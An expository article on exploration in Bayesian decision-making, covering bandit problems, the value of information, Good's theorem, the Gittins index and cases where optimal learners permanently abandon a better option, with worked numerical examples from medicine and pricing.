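# When Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring: Gittins indices, bandit regret and AIXI

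## Exploration, regret and the value of information

An agent faces the exploration–exploitation trade-off when it doesn't fully know the world and can learn about it only by acting. At each step it can exploit, by taking the action that looks best given its current beliefs, or explore, by taking another action partly to learn from the result. Exploring gives up reward now but may bring more later. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have studied this trade-off since the 1930s, and their results bear on whether a very capable AI that learned and chose ideally would keep trying new things or eventually have no reason to.

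The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, which gamblers call one-armed bandits. A player faces a row of machines that look alike but pay out differently. The first application was medical. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, trace the model to a 1933 paper by the biostatistician Thompson. They describe a doctor who has several treatments for one symptom, does not know how well any of them works, and wants to heal as many patients as possible. Patients arrive one at a time, and the doctor sees each result before treating the next. Each treatment is an arm, and each use gives a random reward (1 for a cure, 0 for a failure) from an unknown distribution. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, adds examples such as a news site choosing a headline and a shop choosing a price. In all of these examples,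 the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chooses, so an agent that always chooses the first arm can never find out that the second is better.

The model went unsolved for decades despite its apparent simplicity. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) quotes the statistician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

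### Beliefs, horizon and discounting

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the data. For an arm that can only succeed or fail, the usual prior, as Jacko describes it, is uniform, meaning that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This amounts to having already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The agent adds real results to these counts, so after $s$ successes and $f$ failures its probability of success on the next pull is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. An untried arm gets 1/2, and an arm that has succeeded once in eight pulls gets 2/10.

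The agent's horizon is how far ahead rewards still matter to it. In some problems this is a fixed number of rounds, such as the number of patients in a trial. In others the agent goes on forever but multiplies each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for every step until the reward arrives. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the total is 100, and one can think of the agent as looking about a hundred steps ahead.

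A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward under the agent's own prior. For a fixed number of rounds, it can be found by working backwards. In the last round, the agent has no future choices to inform, so it takes the arm with the highest expected reward. This gives a value to every state of knowledge the agent might be in at that point. Those values determine the best choice in the round before, and so on back to the start. With two success-or-failure arms, Jacko reports computing the best opening choice for trials of up to 4,440 patients on a machine with 31 gigabytes of memory. The method quickly becomes unworkable as arms are added, which is why the Gittins index, a shortcut that John Gittins found for discounted problems in the 1970s, mattered so much.

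A Bayes-optimal agent tries a worse-looking arm only when the gain it expects from better choices later outweighs the immediate loss, and it has no separate rule telling it to explore.

### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work by Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa from around 1960 for the standard ways of measuring it. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Without more information, it takes the sure 0.5, since the gamble's expected reward is 0.4. If it can learn the gamble's outcome before choosing, it takes the gamble when the gamble will pay and the sure 0.5 when it won't. Its expected reward is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so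 the information is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The table lists the terms of the same sum. Each term is the probability of a result multiplied by the option's reward if that result is true.

| | Gamble pays (0.4) | Gamble fails (0.6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gamble | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Better option in each column | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The value of 0.2 depends heavily on the sure payment. If the sure payment rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the information is worth only 0.04. At 1 it is worth nothing, because the agent would have no reason to switch to the gamble even if it learned that the gamble would win. The information is also worth nothing when the sure payment is 0, because the agent would take the gamble whatever it learned. The value peaks at 0.24, when the sure payment is 0.4 and the two options look equally good. The agent is equally uncertain about the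 gamble in all these cases, but the amount by which the information could improve its choice varies.

Information is worth more when the agent can use it repeatedly. Suppose the 0.4 is the agent's probability that the unfamiliar option always pays 1, and the 0.6 its probability that the option always pays 0. Learning which is true then brings an expected gain of 0.2 in every later round, or 2 over ten rounds. (If chance decided the payment afresh each time, one outcome would reveal nothing about the next.) In a bandit problem, the agent has to pull the arm to find out, which lowers its expected reward in that round by 0.1. With one round left, it has no later round in which to recover that loss. With two rounds, trying the option first yields 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 in expectation, against 1.0 for taking the sure payment twice. If the agent discounts over an endless future, exploring is better whenever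 the discount factor is above one third. Below that, the agent never tries the option, even though it sees a 40 per cent chance of doubling its income forever.

### Good's theorem

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian agent. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards; in the bandit it is the reward.) Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on all the known facts about a horse to one based on a few of them, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected payoff. Frank Ramsey, in unpublished notes, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in 1931, and L. J. Savage, in 1954, had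 reached versions of the result before him.

The proof extends the table above to more rows and columns. An agent that looks before choosing can pick the best entry in each column, while one that doesn't look must keep the same row across every column. The sum of the column maxima is at least as large as the largest row sum, so looking first cannot lower expected value. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent that looks to a government that may set a separate tax regime for each state. That government can do no worse than with any single national regime, since it could give every state the same one. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states that, for an experiment with two possible results, the gain is zero exactly when both results lead to the same choice or the agent is already certain which will occur.

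The theorem applies only if the agent gives up nothing to make the observation, including time and other opportunities. The observation must also leave the facts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film scene in which Lou Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry, using it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Even then, the gain is only an expected one, since a tip can mislead someone and leave them worse off than if they had ignored it.

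Where these conditions fail, free evidence can do harm. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in games, when an agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. Ahmed and Salow describe a viewer who glances at an unmarked clock with sixty positions and can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer considers 52, 53 and 54 possible. Two of these are even, so the viewer bets on even and loses. The viewer makes the wrong bet in the same way at every other position. The example requires an agent that cannot tell exactly what evidence it has received, and other philosophers dispute this description of the case. Bandit models exclude the problem by letting the agent see each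 reward exactly.

Good's theorem implies that an ideal agent never has a reason to refuse free information, however much it already knows. The theorem does not show that information is worth giving up reward for, and in a bandit problem, pulling an arm that looks worse always means giving up some expected immediate reward.

### Three meanings of "stops exploring"

An agent may stop exploring because it already knows everything useful to its choice. In the example where the unfamiliar option always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, a single pull reveals which, and no later observation could change the choice. The agent may still be ignorant of a great deal that doesn't affect what it should do. When rewards are random, agents stop for this reason less often than one might expect. With a uniform prior, for example, no finite run of successes and failures reduces the probability that the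 other arm is better to zero.

An agent may also stop exploring while it could still be wrong about which option is best, which economists and statisticians call incomplete learning. Suppose the doctor knows that the standard treatment cures exactly half of patients, while a new one has cured one of the eight patients who received it. From a uniform prior, the estimated cure rate for the new treatment is 0.2, and the probability that it is the better of the two is about 2 per cent. Giving it to one more patient loses 0.3 expected cures. Even if this single trial revealed the true cure rate, the doctor would almost always go back to the standard treatment, so the knowledge would add only about 0.0012 expected cures for each later patient. It would take 256 later patients to make up that loss, but at a discount factor of 0.99 all later patients together count as 99. The Bayes-optimal doctor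 therefore returns to the standard treatment and never uses the new one again, because further results from the standard treatment provide no information that could change the decision.

Some agents are designed to stop exploring in this way. A company comparing two versions of its website may run a test and then keep the winner. Kaufmann and Garivier review one form of this problem, in which the company decides beforehand what risk of picking the wrong version it will accept, then ends the test as early as that risk allows.

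Finally, an agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping. If it tries its worse-looking arm only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it does so 20 times in the first million rounds. The share of exploratory rounds shrinks towards zero, but their number grows without limit, so the agent will always retry an arm that looks bad through bad luck. An observer would find it hard to distinguish this agent from one that has stopped exploring, because it goes long stretches without exploring, such as the one between rounds 524,288 and 1,048,576.

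### Best on average, or good in every world

Whether the doctor who gave up made a mistake depends on the standard. The usual measure in the bandit literature is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the truly best arm. If the best arm pays $\mu^*$ on average and $X_t$ is the reward the agent receives in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t\Big].$$

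Equivalently, regret is the shortfall of each inferior arm multiplied by the expected number of times the agent pulls it, summed over those arms. Suppose a doctor has abandoned a new treatment for an old one that cures half of patients. The doctor loses nothing further if the new treatment cures fewer than half, but if it cures 60 per cent, the expected loss is 100 cures in every thousand patients, indefinitely. The doctor can still be Bayes-optimal, because the prior and the data together give little weight to worlds in which the new treatment is this good.

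A strategy can also be judged by its regret in every possible world. Kaufmann and Garivier call a strategy uniformly efficient if, on every bandit in the class under study, its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds. An agent that can permanently abandon an arm after finitely many pulls generally cannot meet this standard, because that arm might be the best one and have given poor results by chance. In that case, the agent's regret grows in proportion to time. Meeting the standard therefore requires exploration that becomes rarer but never ends, and how quickly it can become rarer depends on how fast regret is allowed to grow.

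*Empirical Bayes Regret Minimization* (2019) calls a regret guarantee for every world a more conservative aim than low average regret over a prior, because the guarantee gives equal attention to likely and unlikely cases. Averaging over a prior uses what the agent already knows, and *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) finds this especially useful for a learner that meets many problems from the same source. But an agent whose prior fits its world badly can be Bayes-optimal and still perform badly for as long as it runs.

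*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) proves that, for a fixed number of rounds and finitely many possible worlds and outcomes, the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the lowest achievable average regret under the least favourable prior. Minimising worst-case regret is then like being Bayesian with a prior that an opponent has picked to make learning as hard as possible.

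Jacko sorts the field's founding work by how it weighs learning against earning rewards. Herbert Robbins's school puts finding the better arm ahead of the rewards earned along the way. The schools of Donald Berry and of Gittins trade the two off, and the horizon or the discount factor determines how much immediate reward to give up for information.

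## The Gittins index, 1974–1979

Gittins's method for weighing learning against reward assumes that the agent acts forever and discounts future rewards at a constant rate. The Bayes-optimal policy is then to give each arm a number, the Gittins index, which depends only on the agent's beliefs about that arm, and always pull the arm with the highest index. This rule also determines when the agent stops exploring.

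### One calculation per arm

Before the 1970s the general method was dynamic programming, the technical name for working backwards from later choices. It needs a value for every combination of beliefs about the arms. Write $x_i$ for its beliefs about arm $i$, $r_i(x_i)$ for the reward it expects from pulling that arm now, and $x_i'$ for its beliefs after seeing the result. The value $F$ of playing optimally then satisfies

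$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \max_i \Big\{ r_i(x_i) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_1,\dots,x_i',\dots,x_n)\big] \Big\}.$$

The trouble is that $n$ arms with $m$ possible states each have $m^n$ joint states, as Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) note in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*. Ten arms with a hundred states each have $10^{20}$. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) give a formula for the number of evaluations in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*. Looking 100 patients ahead takes about 1.12 billion evaluations with three treatments and about 171 billion with four.

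Many people thought the problem hopeless. The tutorial *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats Peter Whittle's story of one eminent colleague asking another how he would react to news of a solution. The other replied that the problem is "not of such a nature that it *can* be solved".

Niño-Mora (2023) recounts in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* that Bradt and colleagues, and separately Richard Bellman, had already studied a special case, the choice between one unknown arm and one whose success rate the agent knows. In the solution to Bellman's discounted version, the agent computes a critical number from its beliefs about the unknown arm and pulls that arm whenever the number is at least the known success rate.

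Gittins and Jones showed that the same kind of number solves the problem for any number of unknown arms. The agent can work out each arm's number as if that arm were the only unknown one, then compare the numbers. They presented the result at a meeting in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974 as *A dynamic allocation index for the sequential design of experiments*. Gittins's 1979 paper, *Bandit Processes and Dynamic Allocation Indices*, set out the general theory and applied it to scheduling, clinical trials and search. For the 100-patient problem, the index cuts the number of evaluations from 1.12 billion to 4,851. Adding treatments does not increase that figure, because all treatments use the same table of indices.

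### A rate of reward, and a break-even payment

The index measures the best rate of reward that an agent can expect from an arm if it is free to give up on it. Suppose the agent pulls the arm at least once and then follows some stopping rule $\tau$, such as "stop at the first failure". The rule may use only what has happened so far. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, illustrates the restriction with David Kendall's comic rule for toast: wait until it smokes, then take it out seven seconds earlier. The Gittins index of an arm in state $x$ is

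$$G(x) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r(x_t) \,\big|\, x_0 = x\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t \,\big|\, x_0 = x\big]}.$$

The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to the stopping time. The denominator is the expected discounted time, which counts a step $t$ rounds away as $\gamma^t$ of a step now. The supremum is the largest ratio that any stopping rule achieves.

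The option in the earlier example has a 0.4 probability of always paying 1, and otherwise always pays 0. The best rule is to try it once and continue only if it pays. The expected discounted reward is $0.4/(1-\gamma)$ and the expected discounted time is $1 + 0.4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the index is $0.4/(1-0.6\gamma)$. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is one third, the index is exactly 0.5, which matches the earlier threshold for an agent with a sure 0.5 available. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the index is about 0.87.

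The index is also a break-even price. Let the agent choose between the arm and a sure payment of $\lambda$ per step, with the freedom to switch from the arm to the payment whenever it likes. Trying the arm first and switching at time $\tau$ is at least as good as taking the payment from the start if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r(x_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\Big],$$

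since both plans collect $\lambda$ from time $\tau$ onwards and those payments cancel. Dividing by the discounted time shows that some stopping rule makes the arm worth trying as long as $\lambda$ is below the index. At the index itself, the agent is indifferent.

This second reading also gives a way to compute the index. Gittins and Jones described the calculation in another paper in 1979. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, guesses a value of $\lambda$, checks whether the arm is worth trying against it, then raises or lowers the guess, halving the remaining interval each time. His program took just over four minutes to find 5,151 indices to within 0.0001.

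### Why the highest index is the best choice

The theorem is that always pulling an arm with the highest index maximises expected total discounted reward. There are many proofs. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives one that needs hardly any algebra.

The Gittins index of an arm is the highest fee per pull at which a gambler, who may quit at any time, would agree to pull it at least once. If a casino starts by charging this fee, the index may fall below it after bad results, and the gambler would then rather quit. The casino responds by cutting the fee to the current index, which makes continuing just worthwhile. It never raises the fee after good results, so the fee at any time, which Weber calls the prevailing charge, is the lowest index the arm has had so far.

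The gambler now chooses among several arms, each with its own prevailing charge. No strategy can make an expected profit, because no single arm offers one at these charges. The expected reward from any strategy is therefore at most the expected charges the gambler pays.

A gambler pays the most in discounted fees by always playing the arm with the highest index. Each arm has its own sequence of fees, which never rises and doesn't depend on when the gambler plays the arm. In Weber's example, one arm's fees run 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another's run 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Discounting makes earlier payments count for more, so the total is largest when the two sequences are merged in descending order: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7 and so on. Always playing the arm with the highest index produces this order.

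That gambler also breaks even. A gambler falls short only by leaving an arm while its index is above its fee, which gives up expected gains that would have offset earlier losses. The index policy never does this, so its expected reward equals its expected fees. Those fees are the largest that any strategy could pay, so no other strategy has a higher expected reward.

### The bonus for uncertainty

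An arm with a known success rate has an index equal to that rate. An uncertain arm has an index higher than its expected reward, because the agent can keep pulling it if the results are good and switch to another arm if they are bad.

With a uniform prior on the success rate and a discount factor of 0.9, stopping after one pull gives a ratio of 0.5, the expected reward of that pull, while stopping at the first failure gives about 0.68. The best plan also continues after one failure if it comes after two successes, which gives a ratio of 0.70, the arm's index. An agent with this discount factor would turn down a sure 0.7 per step to try an arm that it expects to succeed half the time.

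The table shows how the bonus changes with evidence and patience. Every row describes an arm with an estimated success rate of 0.5. The indices for a discount factor of 0.9 come from Weber, and those for 0.99 from Villar and colleagues.

| Results so far | Index at γ = 0.9 | Index at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7029 | 0.8699 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.6346 | 0.7844 |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.5809 | 0.6952 |
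| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.5581 | 0.6504 |

The bonus shrinks as results accumulate, and Edwards notes that after many pulls the average reward approximates the index well. The bonus grows with the discount factor because a more patient agent gains more from finding a good arm. At a discount factor of 0.75, the index of an untried arm is 0.62, according to values from Gittins's 1979 paper reprinted in *Gittens Index* (2019). That index approaches 1, the highest success rate the prior allows, as the discount factor approaches 1.

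The bonus can reverse the order of two arms. With a discount factor of 0.9, a drug that has cured one of three patients has an estimated cure rate of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163. A drug that has cured five of eleven has a higher estimated rate, 0.46, but a lower index, 0.5156. The Bayes-optimal doctor gives the next patient the first drug, accepting a slightly lower chance of a cure in order to learn more from the result.

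### How the rule ends exploration

The doctor who gave up on a new treatment after one cure in eight was following this rule. At a discount factor of 0.9, the new treatment's index is 0.2569 and the standard treatment's is 0.5. Using the standard treatment changes neither index.

With two uncertain arms, the agent may go back and forth for a while. In an example with a discount factor of 0.9, both arms start with an index of 0.7029 and the agent pulls arm A first. If A fails, its index drops to 0.5001 and the agent switches to B. If B then succeeds, fails and succeeds again, its index moves to 0.8001, 0.6346 and 0.7072, always above A's, so the agent stays with B. Three failures in a row after that would lower B's index to 0.4561, and the agent would return to A. But if B keeps doing reasonably well, its index settles towards its true success rate, and only longer and longer runs of failures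 can push the index below 0.5001.

A's index stays at 0.5001 while the agent plays B, because an arm's index changes only when that arm is played. If B's true success rate is above 0.5001, there is a positive probability that B's index never falls below that level, in which case the agent never returns to A. The agent has then abandoned A after a single failure, while still very uncertain about A's success rate. This is incomplete learning, and the error is permanent if A is the better arm.

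The agent stops pulling A while it is still uncertain about A's success rate. A's index is higher than its estimated success rate of one third, and the difference is a bonus for uncertainty. Even with that bonus, the best plan that begins with another pull of A has a lower expected reward than continuing with B.

Abandoning arms early is a practical drawback in medical research. In simulated clinical trials, Villar and colleagues found that bandit rules gave more patients the better treatment but had severely limited statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. When they wrote, no actual trial had used such a rule.

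### What the theorem assumes

*Independent arms.* The agent must learn nothing about the other arms from pulling one. Suppose exactly one of ten arms always pays 1, the other nine pay nothing, and an eleventh arm pays nothing but shows which one pays. At a discount factor of 0.9, pulling the eleventh arm first is worth 9 in total, while trying the ten in turn is worth about 6.5. But the index rule never pulls the eleventh arm, whose index is zero because its own rewards are always zero. More generally, when arms are correlated, the index of an arm can change while the agent is pulling another one.

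*One arm at a time.* If the agent may pull two arms per round, the two arms with the highest indices are not always the best pair. Suppose that A and B each give a reward of 10 once and then nothing, while C gives 9 twice and then nothing. The index rule pulls A and B together, then C in each of the next two rounds, for a total of 35.39 at a discount factor of 0.9. Pulling A with C, then B with C, yields 36.1. The index rule can also fail if the agent has a further choice to make within an arm. Scully and Terenin discuss a search problem in which the agent may either inspect a closed box before taking it or take it unseen. The better option can depend on what the other boxes offer, so a separate calculation for each box is not enough. This problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general.

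*Unplayed arms do not change.* If they did, an arm's old index might no longer describe it. Niño-Mora reports that the problem is PSPACE-hard when unplayed arms can change, even if every change is perfectly predictable. Computer scientists regard PSPACE-hardness as stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

Discounting must be geometric, meaning that the agent multiplies rewards by the same factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. *Learning Algorithms for Markovian Bandits* (Gast, Gaujal and Khun, 2021) describes an equivalent problem without discounting, in which the process ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. However long the agent has been playing, its expected remaining time is the same, so postponing an arm doesn't change the best way to play it later. A fixed deadline removes this property. Suppose three rounds remain, there is no discounting, and one arm gives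 rewards of 0 and then 20, while another gives 0, 0 and then 27. The first arm has the higher average, 10 per round against 9. But playing it first leaves only one round for the second arm, which gives nothing in that round, so the agent gets a total of 20 instead of 27.

The reward from a pull must also not depend on when the agent makes the pull or which arms it pulled before. Guha and Munagala (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, study problems with a deadline in which switching arms carries a penalty or results arrive late. These features violate the condition, and several of the resulting problems are NP-hard.

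### The index today

Scully and Terenin state the theorem for any collection of independent processes, not only slot machines, that an agent advances one at a time. The rewards and transition probabilities must depend only on the state of the process the agent advances. Their version covers discounted problems with bounded rewards and some undiscounted problems in which every process is sure to end. In this setting, a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses a process with the highest index.

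One of their examples shows how the index improves on looking a single step ahead. An agent has an open box containing 10 and can pay 1 each to open two others, but can keep only one prize. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the first, which brings an expected improvement of 1, against 0.6 for the second. But the second box has the higher index, 13 against 12, and when the agent can open both, starting with the second gives a higher expected total, 11.4 against 11.3, because the agent can stop if it finds the 18 and can otherwise still try for the 14.

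The index's exact optimality is easily lost, but the index can remain useful without it. In Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of an expensive system, testing one setting also gives information about similar ones, so the arms are not independent. Scully and Terenin report that a policy based on the index still matched or outperformed most competing methods in benchmark experiments.

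There is usually no such shortcut in more general environments, where an action may change which situations and choices the agent faces next. Duff and Barto describe Bayes-optimal learning in these environments as intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, and use bandits as local approximations to the larger problem.

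## Optimal learners that settle on the wrong option, 1974–2000

An agent that follows the Gittins index can drop the better of two arms after a single failure and never go back to it. Economists reached the same conclusion by studying pricing. In 1974 Michael Rothschild described a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn only by charging prices and seeing who buys. The seller discounts future profit and acts optimally over an endless future, choosing from a finite list of prices that serve as the arms. Rothschild found that this seller is not, in general, certain to end up fully informed about demand, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010).

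The result also suggested why shops charge different prices for the same thing. Two shops can face the same demand, start with the same beliefs and both choose optimally, yet settle on different prices because their first few customers happened to behave differently.

### A seller who stops testing

Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, reduce Rothschild's problem to two customers who arrive one after the other. Each customer values the good at 1 with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise at some lower amount that the seller knows. The seller doesn't know $\lambda$, which is the same for both customers. The seller always makes a sale at the lower price, so learns nothing from charging it. At a price of 1, the seller sells only to a customer who values the good at 1.

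Suppose the lower price, which every customer will pay, is 0.54, and the seller has a uniform prior for $\lambda$, the probability that a customer will pay 1. Charging the first customer 1 brings in 0.5 on average, less than the certain 0.54. But a sale would raise the seller's estimate of $\lambda$ to 2/3, and a refusal would lower it to 1/3, so the seller would charge the second customer 1 after a sale and 0.54 after a refusal. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.54, or about 1.10, compared with 1.08 for charging 0.54 twice. If the lower price is 0.6, charging 1 first yields about 1.13 and charging 0.6 twice yields 1.20, so the seller never tries the higher price. Trying it is worthwhile only when the lower price is below 5/9.

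With an endless line of customers, the seller has more to gain from testing. Charging 1 is an arm with an unknown success rate, and at a discount factor of 0.9 its index starts at 0.70. A seller with a safe price of 0.6 therefore begins by charging 1. If the first customer refuses, the index falls to 0.50 and the seller charges everyone 0.6 from then on. There is still a 16 per cent chance that $\lambda$ is above 0.6, which would make 1 the better price to keep charging.

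### The stopping point, worked out

A slightly simpler case shows exactly when an optimal agent quits and how often it is wrong. A safe arm pays 0.5 every time, and a risky arm pays either 1 or nothing. The risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The agent starts by thinking that good and bad are equally likely.

The agent's beliefs are easiest to follow as odds, the probability that the arm is good divided by the probability that it is bad. The odds start at 1. A good arm is four times as likely as a bad one to produce a success, so each success multiplies the odds by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between successes and failures. With two more failures than successes, they are 1/16, regardless of the number of pulls.

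The agent's score (successes minus failures) goes up or down by one with each pull. Let $f$ be the discounted chance that the score ever falls one level below where it is now. A fall that takes $T$ pulls counts as $\gamma^T$, and a fall that never happens counts as zero. If the arm succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$f = \gamma\,(1 - p + p f^2).$$

The next pull takes one step, hence the factor $\gamma$. With probability $1-p$ it fails and the score has dropped a level. With probability $p$ it succeeds, and the score then has to fall two levels, one after the other, which gives $f^2$. The relevant solution of this quadratic equation is the smaller one,

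$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4\gamma^2 p(1-p)}}{2\gamma p}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, $f$ is 0.2125 for a good arm and 0.8501 for a bad one.

Now suppose the agent considers pulling the risky arm until the score falls one more level, then taking the safe arm for good. Compared with taking the safe arm immediately, each pull gains 0.3 on average if the arm is good and loses 0.3 if it is bad. The expected discounted number of pulls is $(1-f)/(1-\gamma)$. The factors 0.3 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ appear on both sides and cancel, so the plan is worthwhile when

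$$\text{odds of ``good''} > \frac{1 - f_{\text{bad}}}{1 - f_{\text{good}}}.$$

A plan that allows a deeper fall before quitting needs higher odds to break even than the shortest plan does, so if the shortest plan isn't worthwhile, none of the longer ones are.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.190. After one net failure the odds are 0.25, and the agent keeps pulling, although it expects only 0.32 from the next pull. After two net failures the odds are 0.0625, and it stops.

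Setting $\gamma = 1$ in the equation for $f$ turns the discounted chance into an ordinary probability, which shows how often this happens to a good arm. A good arm's score has a 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, probability of ever falling one level and a 1/16 probability of ever falling two. A bad arm's score is certain to fall two levels eventually. The same calculation for more patient agents gives the following results.

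| Discount factor | Odds needed to continue | Net failures at which the agent quits | Chance of abandoning a good arm | Average pulls before quitting a bad arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 2 | 1/16 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.0218 | 3 | 1/64 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.00222 | 5 | 1/1,024 | 8.3 |
| 0.9999 | 0.000222 | 7 | 1/16,384 | 11.7 |

In each row the agent looks about ten times as far ahead as in the row above, and the odds it needs to keep trying the risky arm drop by roughly a factor of ten. Since every net failure divides the odds by four, the agent tolerates only one or two more failures before it abandons that arm.

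### Why the mistake lasts, and why it is still optimal

Once the agent switches to the safe arm, it gets no more data about the risky one. Its probability that the risky arm is good therefore stays at 1/17 (odds of 1 to 16), and it chooses the safe arm in every later round. It would have a reason to check the risky arm again only if the arms could change.

The agent quits because continuing has a negative expected value, even though it still gives the arm a 1/17 chance of being good. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing until the next fall would gain about 2.36 if the arm is good and lose about 0.45 if it is bad. The possible gain is about five times the possible loss, but the arm is sixteen times as likely to be bad as good, so continuing loses 0.28 on average. The probability of 1/17 is also accurate. If many such agents faced arms drawn according to the prior, half would have a bad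 arm, and all of those would quit. Of the half with a good arm, a sixteenth would quit. One quitter in 17 would therefore have left a good arm, which matches the probability each of them assigned.

A more persistent agent would abandon fewer good arms but earn less. The expected discounted total is 5.96 for an agent that quits at one net failure, 6.02 at two and 5.91 at three. An agent that always took the safe arm would get 5, and one that knew from the start which kind of arm it had would get 6.5. Waiting for a third net failure reduces the chance of abandoning a good arm from 1/16 to 1/64, but the extra pulls of bad arms lose more than the agent gains by keeping more good ones.

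In this example, the agent can wrongly give up on a good arm, but it can't keep wrongly choosing a bad one forever, because every further pull provides evidence against it. If both arms are uncertain, the agent can give up on either.

### When beliefs reach the truth

Rothschild's seller had a short list of prices, and a seller free to charge anything might avoid the trap by experimenting a little at a time. In the 1980s, several economists studied the more general question of whether optimal learners escape such traps. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, study a discounting agent whose actions affect both its rewards and what it learns. Under general conditions, the agent's beliefs eventually settle, but not necessarily on the truth. The optimal policy leads the agent to learn everything in only some of the cases they examine.

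A Bayesian agent's beliefs can converge without reaching the truth, as when its probability for the correct model stays at 1/17. The agent's current probability equals its own expectation of its next one, and a quantity with this property that stays between 0 and 1 can't keep swinging by large amounts forever. Harrison and colleagues show that when a seller is unsure which of two demand models is correct, its beliefs converge under every pricing policy, including very bad ones.

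Their example of two demand curves shows how a seller with a continuous range of prices can get stuck. The price $p$ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The chance of a sale is $1.4 - 0.9p$ under the first model and $0.8 - 0.3p$ under the second. The revenue-maximising price is about 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second. But at a price of exactly 1, both models give a 50 per cent chance of a sale, so the seller learns nothing about which model is right from a sale or a refusal. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative.

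A seller that gives the second model a probability of 2/3 expects revenue of $p - 0.5p^2$ from the next customer, which is highest at a price of 1. If the seller looks only one customer ahead, it charges 1, its belief stays at 2/3, and it charges 1 again. It does this even though it is certain that 1 is the wrong price, since 1 is not the best price under either model. The seller permanently loses about 8 per cent of the attainable revenue if the first model is true and about 6 per cent if the second is.

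Making a price test smaller reduces the lost revenue and the value of the information in about the same proportion. Charging one customer 1.1 costs 0.005 in expected revenue. If the seller learned nothing further afterwards, the information would add about 0.00013 to the expected revenue from each later customer. Charging 1.05 instead divides both figures by about four. A patient seller can do better by planning a series of tests. However, Andrew McLennan proved in 1984 that for some pairs of straight-line demand curves, a seller who plans optimally over an endless discounted future has a positive probability of never fully learning which curve is correct, with the seller's prices converging to the uninformative price.

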